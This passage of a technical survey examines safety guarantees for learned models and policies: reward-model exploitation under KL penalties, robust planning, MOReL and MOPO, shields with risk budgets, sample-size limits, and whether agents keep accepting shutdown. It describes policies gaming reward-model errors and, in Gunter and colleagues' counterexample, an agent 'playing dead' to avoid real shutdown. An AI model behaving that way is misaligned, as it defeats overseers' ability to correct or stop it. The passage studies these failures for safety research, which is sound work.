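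Suppose the base policy's score exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for every x above 1. A new policy raises the chance of exceeding 1,000 from 10⁻⁹ to 1%, and otherwise behaves as before. Scores above 1,000 average 1,500, so the mean score rises by about 15, and the new policy's divergence from the base policy is 0.15 nats. Another policy raises the chance of exceeding a million from 10⁻¹⁸ to 0.001%. Its mean score also rises by about 15, because its high scores are a thousand times larger than the first policy's and occur a thousandth as often, but its divergence is only 0.0003 nats. If the base scores had an exponential tail with a mean of 1, raising the mean by 15 would require a divergence of at least 12 nats.

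If the extreme scores come from errors in the reward model, the true quality of the responses hardly changes, since the new policy differs from the base policy on so few of them. The same calculation applies to harm. If harm under the base policy is heavy-tailed, even a tiny KL divergence from that policy allows an unlimited increase in expected harm. But a 0.1-quantilizer can cause at most ten times the base policy's expected harm, whatever the shape of the tail.

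If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of a light-tailed true value, weakening the KL penalty can raise the average true value without limit, as raising the score threshold did. This can fail if the errors depend on the true value. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, the true value is normally distributed, and the reward model makes unbiased, light-tailed errors only on options within one standard deviation of the average. The highest scores come mostly from near-average options whose errors happen to be large and positive, so searching harder yields options that are only average.

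To find out which case real reward models resemble, Kwa and colleagues tested two, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random strings with each model, and 16,000 texts written by a chat model with the larger one. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed, although the larger model's distribution for random strings was ambiguous.

They then searched for texts that the larger reward model scored unusually highly. The best one was so unlikely under the chat model that producing it 1% of the time would take 13.35 nats of divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. The same divergence could restrict the chat model to the top-scoring 1 in 600,000 of its responses. This is evidence that the problem doesn't affect these reward models, but the search covered only a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts. Light-tailed scores also don't prove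 that the errors are independent of quality.

Training may also never find the policies in the theorem, because many other policies also score highly. Kwa and colleagues think the danger is more likely when developers hold the divergence to a fixed value. Once errors account for most of a policy's score, making the errors larger raises the score more than improving quality does.

Developers can prevent the problem by capping the reward. But if real gains and losses are themselves heavy-tailed, as in stock trading, a cap removes any reason to avoid the largest losses.

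### Limits stricter than KL

A limit on the Rényi divergence of order 2 bounds the increase in mean score in the example with the 1/x³ tail. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy's mean score can exceed the base policy's by at most √(χ² × variance of the base scores), where χ² is the policy's chi-squared divergence from the base policy. The variance in the example is 0.75, and a Rényi divergence of 0.1 corresponds to χ² = 0.105. The mean can therefore rise by at most 0.28 under a Rényi limit of 0.1, but by any amount under a KL limit of 0.1.

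Zhang and colleagues prove a related bound for Rényi divergence of any order above 1, when the chance that the score exceeds x falls roughly like e^(−x^θ) for some positive θ. Fixing the divergence then limits the gain in average score, but the limit grows quickly as θ gets smaller and the tail gets heavier.

They also analyze best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n responses and returns the one with the highest score. Under their assumptions, its Rényi divergence from the base model is at most ln n at every order, because a response can be returned only if it is among the n samples and so becomes at most n times as likely. Best-of-10 sampling therefore has the same tenfold limit as a 0.1-quantilizer.

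Common reward models appear light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so Zhang and colleagues created heavy tails artificially by raising reward scores to powers of up to 10. They then trained a small language model on these rewards. With a KL penalty, a higher training score did not reliably mean a higher score from a stronger reward model used only for evaluation. The two scores rose together more consistently with higher-order Rényi penalties. The theorem limits only how far the training score can rise, so it doesn't show that true quality improves.

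Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, do obtain a guarantee for the true reward. They assume that the proxy reward and the true reward have some correlation ρ above zero over the states and actions that the base policy visits. If we measure gains over the base policy in standard deviations, then

true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1−ρ²)χ²)]/ρ.

The square root appears because the part of the proxy that is uncorrelated with the true reward has variance 1−ρ², and Cauchy–Schwarz limits how much a policy can gain from it. If ρ = 0.8, χ² = 0.25 and the proxy gain is 0.5, the true gain is at least 0.25.

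In this bound, χ² compares how often the two policies visit each state and action, whereas the usual RLHF penalty compares only the actions they choose in each state. The difference matters when one unusual action leads somewhere entirely new, as when the robot turns onto the ramp at a single junction.

χ² also reacts strongly to rare states. If a policy raises the share of its steps in some state from 10⁻⁹ to 1%, χ² is about 100,000, while the KL divergence is only 0.15. The guarantee then promises nothing, which is appropriate, because a correlation measured under the base policy contains almost no information about that state.

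Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties on visits with penalties on actions in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose regulation, and in RLHF. Penalties on visits led to higher true reward in all four settings, and χ² was less sensitive than KL to the strength of the penalty. The researchers had to estimate the divergence between visits with an additional neural network, so the trained policies don't come with a proven bound.

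Developers can also change the reward model instead of the penalty. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), policies trained on a deliberately cautious reward model did better without a KL penalty than with one, although they ended up far from the base policy. With an ordinary reward model, removing the penalty made results much worse. The experiment measured how often a policy's responses won comparisons, and a one-in-a-billion failure would not visibly change that rate.

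## Planning and acting only where the model can be trusted

Quantilizers and KL limits keep a policy close to a base policy that people already trust. Engineers without such a base policy can try to rely on the world model only where it is accurate. They can plan against the worst model that fits their data, add a penalty wherever the model is uncertain, or check each action at runtime and replace it if the predicted risk is too high. All these methods need an estimate of the model's error in each state, and that estimate matters most in states where there is the least data to check it.

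### Planning against the worst model in a set

A robust Markov decision process has a set of possible transition rules instead of a single one. Iyengar (2005), in *Robust Dynamic Programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, worked out how to plan in one. For each state and action, the engineers specify a set U(s,a) of possible next-state distributions. The planner then minimizes harm on the assumption that an opponent always picks the most harmful distribution in the set:

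V(s) = min over a of [c(s,a) + γ · max over p in U(s,a) of Σ p(s′)V(s′)].

The opponent picks separately for every state and action, so the backward recursion that solves an ordinary planning problem also solves this equation.

Suppose each set is a total variation ball, which contains every distribution within distance r of the model's prediction. The opponent then does the most harm by moving probability r from the least harmful outcomes to the most harmful one. On the icy ramp, r = 0.29 lets the opponent raise the probability of a slide from 0.01 to 0.30.

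If the set contains the true distribution for every state and action, the true harm of any policy is at most its worst-case harm, because the opponent could choose the true distribution. Like the simulation lemma, this bound holds for whichever policy the planner picks.

Whether the method helps depends on the size of the sets. If we treat the ramp and the back route as single actions with predicted risks of 1% and 2%, setting r = 0.05 for both gives worst-case risks of 6% and 7%. The planner still takes the ramp, and the 6% bound is wrong because the ramp's true risk of 30% lies outside the set. With r = 0.29 for both, the worst-case risks are 30% and 31%. The bound is now correct, but the planner still takes the ramp because adding the same amount to both risks cannot change their order. The planner changes its choice only if the ramp gets a larger set than the back route.

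Counting can provide such sets in small problems. Suppose three of the ten logged drives up the ramp ended in a slide, as did 40 of 2,000 logged trips round the back. For n observations of a yes-or-no outcome, Hoeffding's inequality gives a radius of √(ln(2/0.05)/(2n)) at 95% confidence, which is 0.43 for the ramp and 0.03 for the back route. Adding these to the observed frequencies of 30% and 2% gives worst cases of 73% and 5%, so the planner goes round the back. This calculation does not use the neural network's prediction of 1%. A robot that steers by camera images has no such counts. Dann and colleagues object that robust methods often need a set defined in advance, which engineers do not have when they learn the model from data.

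The method can also be far too cautious. A total variation ball includes distributions in which the robot jumps from the middle of the site straight into the road. With r = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, the opponent can put the robot in the road with a probability of at least 63% under any policy, even one that never leaves the loading bay. The planner then has little basis for telling safe policies from dangerous ones. Engineers can restrict each set to outcomes that are physically possible from that square, but the guarantee then also depends on their being right about what is possible. Letting the opponent pick a distribution separately for each state and action makes the method more pessimistic still, because the opponent can make every ramp icy and every brake fail on the same day.

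### MOReL and MOPO

In 2020, two methods for offline learning from a fixed set of logs applied the same caution to learned models of continuous systems.

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2020) divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. A pair is known if the model's total variation error on it is at most some small α. The method then changes the model so that any unknown pair leads to a halt state that gives the worst possible reward forever, and plans in the changed model.

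The guarantee for harm follows from the simulation lemma. Give the halt state a cost of 1 per step, and imagine the real world with the same halt state added. A policy's harm in this altered world is at least its true harm, since nothing can be worse than halting. The altered world and the changed model differ by at most α everywhere, because they agree completely on the unknown pairs. Therefore

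true harm ≤ harm in the changed model + γα/(1−γ)².

With α = 0.0001 and γ = 0.99, the last term is about 1 out of 100. The original lemma needed the model to be accurate everywhere, but here the model only has to be accurate on the pairs that the detector marks as known.

The price appears in the bound on regret. For costs between 0 and 1, the chosen policy's harm exceeds that of any comparison policy by at most

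2γα/(1−γ)² + E[γᵀ]/(1−γ),

where T is the step at which the comparison policy first takes an unknown action. If a good policy does this at step 20, the second term is 82 out of 100, so the guarantee hardly protects against missing that policy. At step 500 the term is only 0.7. Suppose the detector requires at least 50 logged steps. It correctly closes the ramp, but it also closes the back route, because the gate there appears in only two logged steps. The model is exact at the gate, but the robot stays in the loading bay.

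MOPO lets the policy cross uncertain regions at a price. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract λu(s,a) from the reward at each step, where u estimates the model's error. For harm, the planner adds λu(s,a) to the cost. If u is at least the true total variation distance for every state and action, and λ = γ/(1−γ), then

true harm ≤ predicted harm + λ × (expected discounted sum of u along the simulated trajectory).

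MOPO's regret bound follows from the exact form of the simulation lemma. Its regret against any comparison policy is at most twice that policy's penalty, so MOPO should do nearly as well as any policy that stays where the model is accurate.

With γ = 0.99, λ is 99. If u is 0.01 at every step, the penalty adds up to 99 out of 100, and the bound excludes almost nothing. In practice, engineers choose much smaller values of λ by trial and error. A smaller λ can still be valid if the system recovers from mistakes, but someone has to show that it does.

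### When the error estimate is wrong

The proofs assume that α and u are correct. In practice, both methods train several neural networks on the same logs. MOReL marks a pair as unknown if any two networks' predictions differ enough. MOPO sets u to the largest standard deviation that any network predicts. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this choice has no theoretical guarantee.

When the networks disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but they can also agree and all be wrong. Five networks trained on the robot's logs could all learn from the many dry ramps and predict a 1% risk on the icy one. The penalty for disagreement would then be near zero on the icy ramp, where the model is most dangerous.

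A penalty can lead to a good choice and still fail as a safety bound. If a slide causes a one-time loss of 1 unit, then λ = 1 is enough, and any u above 0.01 makes the ramp look worse than the back route. But the bound on the ramp's risk is correct only if u is at least 0.29. The optimizer's curse also applies to the penalty, because a search over many routes will favour those where u is too low. Good benchmark scores are weak evidence that u is right, since penalties may instead have helped by addressing the edge-of-reach problem that Sims and colleagues found.

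An error estimate is calibrated if errors exceed its stated limits as often as it predicts. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, use conformal prediction to set those limits from recent errors. Their robots have hidden properties, such as friction, that can change from one episode to the next. The system estimates the current dynamics from recent steps, predicts where each candidate action would lead, adds a margin for prediction error, and rejects actions that would then come too close to danger.

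Conformal prediction can set a margin that the next error will stay within 95% of the time by sorting 99 past errors and taking the 95th smallest. This works for any distribution of errors, but it requires the past and next errors to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A policy that moves into new states breaks this condition. Kwon and colleagues use an adaptive version that adjusts the margin as errors come in, but the adjustment comes too late if the first large error causes the accident.

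Even with exchangeable errors, the 95% coverage is an average over situations. The ramp accounts for one logged step in 10,000, so the margin could be too small on every drive up the ramp and still cover 99.99% of all steps. Guaranteeing a very small risk also takes many observations. A margin that fails at most once in 1,000 steps requires at least 999 past errors, and one that fails at most once in 20,000 requires 19,999. Kwon and colleagues report that their method balances reward and safety better than earlier methods, including when hidden properties differ from those in training. Their theory relates prediction error to the average cost per step, which is a weaker guarantee than a limit on the probability of ever having an accident.

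*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) gives direct evidence that poor calibration can lead to safety violations. A Gaussian process predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each next state, and the standard deviation usually grows with distance from the data. The safety theorem assumes that the true error stays within a fixed multiple of this standard deviation. Early in training, this assumption did not yet hold, and the system broke its safety constraints. By the end of training, it had no violations in five runs on each of ten simulated control tasks. The calibration therefore improved with experience of the same task, including some unsafe experience.

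The method also assumes that uncertainty over future states is normally distributed, which Goodall and Belardinelli found roughly true in most of the tasks. For a risk of one in 100,000, the limit lies 4.26 standard deviations from the mean. If the errors had the same standard deviation but followed a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, they would exceed that limit 0.26% of the time, about 260 times as often. To confirm a risk of one in 100,000 at 95% confidence, engineers would need about 300,000 independent test predictions with no errors beyond the limit.

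### Training the model against the policies that would expose it

Instead of avoiding the model's mistakes, engineers can go looking for them. The game that Dann and colleagues set up needs a player that finds the policy with the largest gap between predicted and real value. Searching over policies directly is expensive, so they turn it into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, which they call the Error-MDP. It has the real states, actions and transitions, but the reward at each step is the model's one-step error there, measured in Wasserstein distance. If predicted values change by at most L per unit of distance, then for every policy

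gap ≤ γ · L · (largest return in the Error-MDP).

The proof uses the exact simulation lemma again. For the robot, a policy that maximizes this return would repeatedly drive up the icy ramp.

The algorithm works in rounds. A second network, the critic, learns to distinguish real next states from predicted ones and so estimates where the model is wrong. The algorithm collects more data where the estimated error is large and trains the model on it, until the critic can barely distinguish the model's predictions from real states. In one test, the initial data contained few examples of difficult dynamics, such as a foot hitting the ground. Across five simulated control tasks, the final models' errors on these dynamics were 1.55 to 2.20 times smaller than those of models trained in the standard way. On a pendulum task, the error on the difficult dynamics fell from 0.178 to 0.081, but the average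 error rose from 0.055 to 0.076.

In a second test, Dann and colleagues examined model exploitation directly. After a million steps in the real environment (itself a physics simulator), they trained a new policy entirely in the learned model, with no penalty for uncertainty. On all four tasks, it did nearly as well in the real environment as the best possible policy. When an ordinary reward-seeking policy had collected the data and the model had been trained in the standard way, the new policy failed on three of the four tasks.

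This is good evidence that targeted data reduces exploitation, but it doesn't show that δ is small. Dann and colleagues' theorem proves only an upper bound, although they call the link between the two problems a duality. The Error-MDP rewards all errors, including ones with no effect on harm, so the policy it finds may not be the one with the largest gap. Their finite-data guarantees contain a coverage constant, and they acknowledge that the guarantee fails if the data misses states that an exploiting policy would visit.

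The method also has to cause the mistakes it learns from. A hundred drives up the ramp would be enough to estimate its risk to within about 9 percentage points, but around 30 of them would end in a slide into the road. If the critic misses an error, nothing directs the system to collect data there, and the error stays in the model. As with other forms of retraining, both problems are worst for rare catastrophes.

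### A shield with a risk budget

A shield checks the planned policy's actions one at a time without changing the policy itself. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains two policies: a task policy that learns to earn reward, and a backup policy that learns to minimize the probability of ever breaking a safety rule. Before each action, the shield calculates the risk of taking the proposed action once and then following the backup policy. If that risk is below the step's budget, ε_t, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action.

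The rule can depend on the past, for example "return to the surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver". A small automaton tracks the relevant history, and adding its state to the environment's state makes the problem Markov again.

The budgets limit the total risk for any task policy, however it was trained. While the backup policy acts, the risk of a violation stays the same on average. Each time the task policy acts, the risk from that point on is below ε_t. The total risk is therefore at most

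(backup policy's risk at the start) + Σ ε_t.

The published theorem leaves out the first term. It requires only that the starting risk and the sum of the budgets are each below the permitted total, ε. Suppose ε is 5% and the robot starts on a ledge, where the backup policy has a 4% chance of slipping as it backs away. The budget for this step is 0.1%, so the shield rejects the task policy's action and the backup policy backs away. Once the robot is on safe ground, the budget is 4.9%, and the task policy takes an action with a risk just under that. The budgets add up to 5%, but the total risk is 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.049, or about 8.7%. Counting the starting risk as part of the total easily fixes the error.

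### How accurate the shield's model must be

If the engineers know the true transition rule, they can calculate these risks exactly. If they have to learn it, RECREG makes two further assumptions.

The first assumption is that danger shows up within some number of steps H. If an action's risk of ever causing a violation exceeds the budget, its risk within H steps must exceed it too. Goodall and Belardinelli give the example of a car that has passed its minimum stopping distance and will soon crash. The assumption fails for slow dangers. If a robot parked on a ledge slips with probability 0.0001 per step, its risk over 30 steps is 0.3%, but it is certain to fall eventually.

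The other assumption is that the total variation distance between model and world is at most ε′/H for every state and action, where ε′ is no larger than the step's budget. Over H steps, these errors can change the probability of a violation by at most H × ε′/H = ε′. The shield therefore allows an action only if its predicted risk is at most ε_t − ε′.

This condition is hard to meet. Suppose the delivery robot is allowed a total risk of 5% over 1,000 steps, and any danger shows up within 20 steps. Splitting the total evenly gives ε_t = 0.00005 per step. If half of this is for model error, δ can be at most 0.00000125. Learning such an accurate model by counting would take about 3 × 10¹⁴ visits to each of the robot's 2,000 combinations of square and move, according to RECREG's formula without its constants and logarithms. If the engineers knew that each move could lead to only five squares,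 they would need about a hundredth as many visits.

The even split also stops the robot from doing useful work. If the back route's 2% risk is spread evenly over 20 steps, each step carries a risk of about 0.1%, or twenty times the budget for a step. The shield rejects every step, although a whole trip would fit well within the total budget of 5%. Goodall and Belardinelli say the even split is typically too conservative. They suggest keeping a running balance and deducting only the risk the system actually takes at each step.

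For a run with no time limit, the budgets have to shrink so that their sum stays finite. One choice is ε_t = 6ε/(π²(t+1)²). With ε = 5%, H = 20 and a model error of 0.000001, the allowance for model error exceeds the budget from the 39th step on. Unless the model improves, the shield then rejects every action the task policy proposes, and the backup policy chooses them all instead.

### Small problems and large ones

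Goodall and Belardinelli tested RECREG on nine small tasks, mostly grid worlds, where a computer can list every state. The table gives the percentage of safe episodes near the end of training, averaged over ten runs. The model-free version learns the risks without a transition model.

| Task | Required | Model-free | Model-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 96 | 96.1 | 98.5 |
| Bridge crossing | 95 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
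| Bridge crossing, second version | 99 | 99.5 | 98.5 |
| Colour grid, rule 1 | 95 | 99.6 | 98.0 |
| Colour grid, rule 2 | 95 | 99.6 | 99.3 |
| Larger colour grid, rule 1 | 99 | 98.0 | 98.6 |
| Larger colour grid, rule 2 | 99 | 97.8 | 96.7 |
| Larger colour grid, rule 3 | 99 | 97.9 | 99.6 |
| Mini Pacman | 99 | 89.4 | 98.4 |

The paper says the safety target is met in almost all cases, but each version meets it in only five of the nine tasks. Most of the shortfalls are small, and they occur mainly in the larger problems, where the risks are harder to learn. This doesn't contradict the theorems, which apply once the system has visited every state and action often enough.

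In Mini Pacman, the model-based version was fairly safe but earned an average return of only 0.063. An agent with the same kind of shield and the true transition rule earned 0.995 and stayed safe in 99.7% of episodes. Most of the reward was therefore lost because the system had to learn the dynamics, not because the shield blocked useful behaviour.

For tasks with camera images, Goodall and Belardinelli use DreamerV3, which learns a compressed world model and trains policies inside it. Before each action, the shield simulates 512 possible futures of 30 or 50 steps and counts those that break the rule. The theory applies to these tasks only if the learned model is accurate enough, which they assume but do not measure.

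The paper's settings would not give a guarantee even with a perfect model. The risk budget is 0.01 per step and episodes last 1,000 steps or more, so the bound on total risk is at least 10, which rules nothing out because a probability cannot exceed 1. Limiting total risk to 5% over 1,000 steps would need a budget of 0.00005 per step, but the smallest nonzero risk that 512 simulations can estimate is 1/512, about 0.002. The paper's formula requires roughly 106,000 simulations for the precision listed in its settings.

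The measured results are still useful. The next table compares DreamerV3 with and without the shield in Safety Gym, where a simulated vehicle drives to a goal past hazards.

| Task | Reward, no shield | Violation rate, no shield | Reward, RECREG | Violation rate, RECREG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 22.2 | 5.6% | 17.3 | 0.5% |
| PointGoal2 | 20.6 | 18.8% | 7.9 | 2.1% |
| CarGoal1 | 17.4 | 8.4% | 7.6 | 0.4% |

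The shield removed about 90% or more of the violations, but on two of the tasks it also reduced the reward by more than half. If the rates are shares of steps, 0.5% is about five violations in a 1,000-step episode. In the video game Seaquest, safety and reward conflicted less. With the rule about returning to the surface, the shield lowered the violation rate from 0.18% to 0.025%, and the average score was slightly higher than without the shield.

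The deep version of RECREG has a weakness that the theorems rule out by assumption. The same world model trains the backup policy and calculates its risk. If the model wrongly predicts that brakes work on ice, the backup policy will learn to brake, and the shield will let the robot drive towards the road at full speed because the model predicts that braking will stop the robot.

### Earlier shields and a given backup controller

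An earlier version of the method appears in Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*. To estimate the risk over n steps to within ε, it requires the KL divergence from world to model to be at most ε²/(2n²) in every state. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is then at most ε/(2n) per step, or ε/2 over n steps, which leaves the other half of ε for simulation error. For ε = 0.01 and n = 30, the divergence can be at most about 0.00000006. Goodall and Belardinelli call this assumption "quite strong" and suggest that it may only need to hold in the states that matter for safety.

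In Safety Gym, this shield reduced violations during training by 43% to 63% compared with a method that only penalized unsafe behaviour, but it also earned less reward. At first, the vehicle made little progress because the task policy kept heading through a hazard while the backup policy kept braking. Adding predicted violations as a penalty in the task policy's training reduced this conflict.

Goodall and Belardinelli's Gaussian-process shield uses an existing backup controller instead of learning one. They assume that engineers already have a simple controller and a region of states in which it keeps the system, whatever disturbances occur. The shield allows an action only if the learned model predicts that the backup controller could then return the system to this region within a fixed number of steps without entering an unsafe state. A model error can still make the shield approve an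 action from which the system cannot return, but it doesn't change what the backup controller does, as it can in the deep version of RECREG.

Finding such a region is hard for complicated machines. A simulated one-legged hopping robot never fell and earned the full 1,000 points for staying upright, but the region was so small that the shield overrode the learned policy at every step.

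## What a guarantee needs before it covers deployment

Robust planning, penalties, shields and the simulation lemma all require someone to state how wrong the model can be. The direct way to find out is to try every action in every state many times and compare the results with the model's predictions.

*Pure Exploration Bandit Problem with General Reward Functions Depending on Full Distributions* (2021) uses an inequality that gives the number of tries. Suppose an action has k possible outcomes and engineers record n independent tries. With probability at least 1−p, the total variation distance between the recorded frequencies and the true probabilities is at most

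√(k/(4n)) + √(ln(1/p)/(2n)).

The first term grows with k because many small errors add up, and the second allows for an unlucky sample. With k = 1,000 possible outcomes, reaching a distance of 0.01 at 95% confidence takes about 2.9 million tries. *The Optimal Approximation Factor in Density Estimation* (2019) also shows that, ignoring constants, k/ε² tries are enough for a distance of ε.

The delivery robot is an easier case if each move can lead to only five places. But the engineers need all 2,000 combinations of square and move to be right at once, so each can use only 1/2,000 of the permitted 5% chance of error. The table shows the time needed if each step takes one second, and the resulting limit on the gap between predicted and real harm for γ = 0.99.

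| Target δ | Tries of each combination | Total driving time | Limit on the gap, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 117,000 | 7 years | 50 |
| 0.001 | 11.7 million | 740 years | 9.0 |
| 0.0001 | 1.17 billion | 74,000 years | 0.98 |

Engineers avoid this burden by assuming that similar states behave similarly, which led the neural network to predict 1% on the icy ramp. For a robot that steers by camera images, the number of possible next images is practically unlimited. *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support* (2020) notes that with infinitely many outcomes, no single sample size is enough to learn every distribution. However many samples the engineers take, the true distribution could be spread evenly over far more outcomes, and the samples would miss almost all of them.

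Checking a finished model can take fewer samples than learning the probabilities from nothing. For k outcomes and a fixed distance, a test can tell an exactly correct model from a clearly wrong one with about √k samples. A pass is reliable evidence that the model is not clearly wrong, but the test is only guaranteed to pass models that are exactly right or extremely close. To be sure of passing every model that is good enough, the engineers need a tolerant test, which takes about k/log k samples, according to *Identity testing under label mismatch* (2021). For a million outcomes, ignoring constants, that is about 72,000 samples instead of 1,000.

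Tolerating small errors also takes more samples as the standard gets stricter. For a test that should pass models with error up to ε₁ and fail those with error above ε₂, *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (2021) shows that the number of extra samples depends on ε₁/ε₂², not on ε₁/ε₂. Setting the limits at 0.05 and 0.1 makes ε₁/ε₂² equal to 5. Dividing both limits by ten raises it to 50.

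### Testing the policy instead of the model

Engineers who have already chosen a policy can skip the model and count how often the policy fails. If the true failure rate is q, then n independent trials all succeed with probability (1−q)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, 1995) recommend this rule of three to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. After n operations without one, the 95% upper limit on its probability is 3/n.

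Engineers need about 3 million trials without a failure to show that a failure rate is below one in a million. A robot that makes 20 trips a day would take 411 years to complete them, and a fleet of 100 would take about four years. One failure raises the requirement to 4.7 million trials.

This still takes far less data than certifying the model. If a trip takes 20 steps, a model can support the same claim only if δ is below about 0.00000005, and by the inequality above, showing that would take around 5 × 10¹⁵ tries of every combination. But a certificate for δ would cover every policy. The 3 million trips cover only the policy that made them, so the engineers have to start the count again if they retrain it. They also can't keep testing new versions until one passes, because a policy with a failure rate of exactly one in a million has a 5% chance of passing. With twenty such policies, the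 chance that at least one passes is 64%.

The trials have to take place in the real world, since failures in a simulator only measure the risk in the model. If the true rate is one in 100,000, 3 million trips would include about 30 failures. The engineers would stop after the first, but even one failure is unacceptable if it is a catastrophe.

### Probably approximately aligned policies

A theorem can state how accurate a model must be, even if nobody can measure whether the model is that accurate. Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, prove such a theorem for an AI system that makes decisions for a whole society, such as setting tax rates. Each person has a utility between U_min and U_max in every state of society, and a formula such as the average combines these utilities into social welfare. A policy is "probably approximately aligned" if, with a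 stated probability, its expected discounted welfare is within ε of the best that any policy could achieve.

Such a policy exists, and a computer can calculate it, if for every state and action

KL(world ‖ model) < ε²(1−γ)⁶ / (8(U_max − U_min)²).

For γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and a utility range of 1, the limit on the KL divergence is 1.25 × 10⁻¹³. Total welfare can vary by 100, so the theorem allows a loss of 1% of the range. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance has to be below 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. Giving an event half its true probability is enough to break the KL condition, unless the event is rarer than about one in 1.5 trillion per step.

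For the same loss, the simulation lemma would allow a larger δ, about 0.00005, if the planner found the model's best policy exactly. Berdoz and Wattenhofer plan by random simulation, so their estimate of each action's value is slightly off. Their proof lets these errors increase the loss at every step, which adds a third factor of 1/(1−γ) to the two in the lemma. Their proof also covers infinitely many states, which the planner handles by exploring a tree of sampled futures. But with four actions and the numbers above, their formulas require a tree more than 1,000 steps deep and over 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ simulated transitions for a single decision.

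The theorem shows that a sufficiently accurate model of society would yield an aligned policy, but not that anyone could build such a model. Berdoz and Wattenhofer acknowledge that the model's accuracy can be measured exactly only if the true dynamics are already known, and they suggest using a conservative estimate instead. They also assume that people's preferences never change and that people can judge entire states of society. Like other bounds on regret, the theorem does not limit the harm itself.

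### A safeguard for black-box policies

Because such accuracy is unlikely, Berdoz and Wattenhofer also propose a weaker guarantee for policies that nobody understands. They call an action safe if the best possible policy could still, on average, achieve welfare of at least ω from wherever the action leads. The safeguard estimates the value of each action, assuming the best possible decisions afterwards, and allows only actions whose estimate is at least

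γω + U_max + α.

The first two terms follow from the definition of value. An action's value is its immediate welfare, which is at most U_max, plus γ times the welfare still achievable afterwards. If this value is at least γω + U_max, the welfare still achievable afterwards must be at least ω. The last term, α, is a margin for error in the estimate. The part of α that comes from the world model is 2(U_max − U_min)/(1−γ)² times a bound on the total variation distance.

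The black-box policy then chooses among the allowed actions, keeping their usual relative probabilities. (The published formula divides by the removed probability instead of the remaining probability, so the new probabilities don't add up to 1.) If no action is allowed, the system stops.

Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and ω = 50 out of a possible 100. With a perfect model and unlimited simulation, an action needs an estimated value of 50.5. A model error of 0.001 raises this threshold to 70.5, and an error of 0.0025 raises it to 100.5, which no action can reach. A worse model therefore makes the system less useful but not less safe, as long as the engineers have not underestimated its error. If they believe the error is 0.001 when it is really 0.01, the threshold is far too low and nothing in the method reveals the mistake.

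The definition of safety is also permissive. Only the average outcome counts, so an action with a 50% chance of ruining society passes if the outcomes in the other 50% of cases are good enough. A policy could also pass by keeping good futures available forever without ever choosing one.

### When an agent accepts shutdown in one environment but not in another

A guarantee might carry over to deployment if small changes in the environment could cause only small changes in behaviour. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) study this for one behaviour, whether an agent lets people shut it down. They represent shutdown as a set of states the agent can never leave, and ask whether an agent that reaches those states in one environment also reaches them in a similar one.

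The first case is agents that are nearly optimal for a known reward. Suppose that in the original environment, every policy within 2 units of the best reaches shutdown in at most 50 steps on average. Then in any sufficiently similar environment, every policy within 1 unit of the best reaches shutdown in at most 51 steps on average, provided that no other state there is too similar to shutdown.

"Similar" here refers to a bisimulation metric, which compares two states by their rewards and by where each action leads:

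d(s₁,s₂) = max over actions of [c_R · (difference in reward) + c_T · (Wasserstein distance between the next-state distributions)].

The weights c_R and c_T add up to 1. The Wasserstein distance uses d itself to measure how far apart the next states are, so two states are close only if their whole futures are similar. The distance between two environments is the largest distance from any state in either one to the nearest state in the other. The environments can therefore have different numbers of states, which total variation distance does not allow.

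The result fails without the condition about states that resemble shutdown. In the counterexample, an agent in a state that looks like shutdown can choose an action that gives it a tiny chance of waking up at every step. Gunter and colleagues call this "playing dead". The second environment differs from the first mainly in its off switch, because every route to real shutdown now leads to the fake state instead. The chance of waking up can be as small as we like, so the two environments can be almost identical, but the agent never truly shuts down in the second one. A cooperative agent could choose to stay in the fake state forever, but the best policy leaves because it can earn more reward elsewhere.

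This case has the same problem as the robot on the ledge. If a model treats the fake state as real shutdown, its one-step error equals the agent's chance of waking up at each step. If that chance is 0.0001, the agent has a 9.5% chance of waking within 1,000 steps and a 63% chance within 10,000 steps.

The second case covers a fixed policy whose action probabilities change smoothly with its input. For a language model, each state includes the embedding of a text, the list of numbers that represents the text inside the model, and each action is the next token. A small enough change in the environment can lower the probability of shutdown only gradually. The limit on the rate of decrease depends on λ, the largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix for the states from which shutdown is still reachable. If λ = 0.99, which corresponds to a typical wait of 100 steps, and there is one shutdown state,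 the probability falls by at most about 10,100 times the size of the change. A change of 0.000001 could then lower it by about one percentage point. The size of the change is summed over all states and actions, and a language model has an extremely large number of them.

Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may be too narrow to cover any realistic difference between testing and deployment. They expect this problem to get worse as models become more capable, because a model that can tell test inputs from real ones will represent them further apart. Eventual shutdown is also a weak form of safety, because an agent with a one-in-a-million chance of shutting down at each step satisfies the definition but could do a great deal of harm first.

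### Guaranteed safe AI

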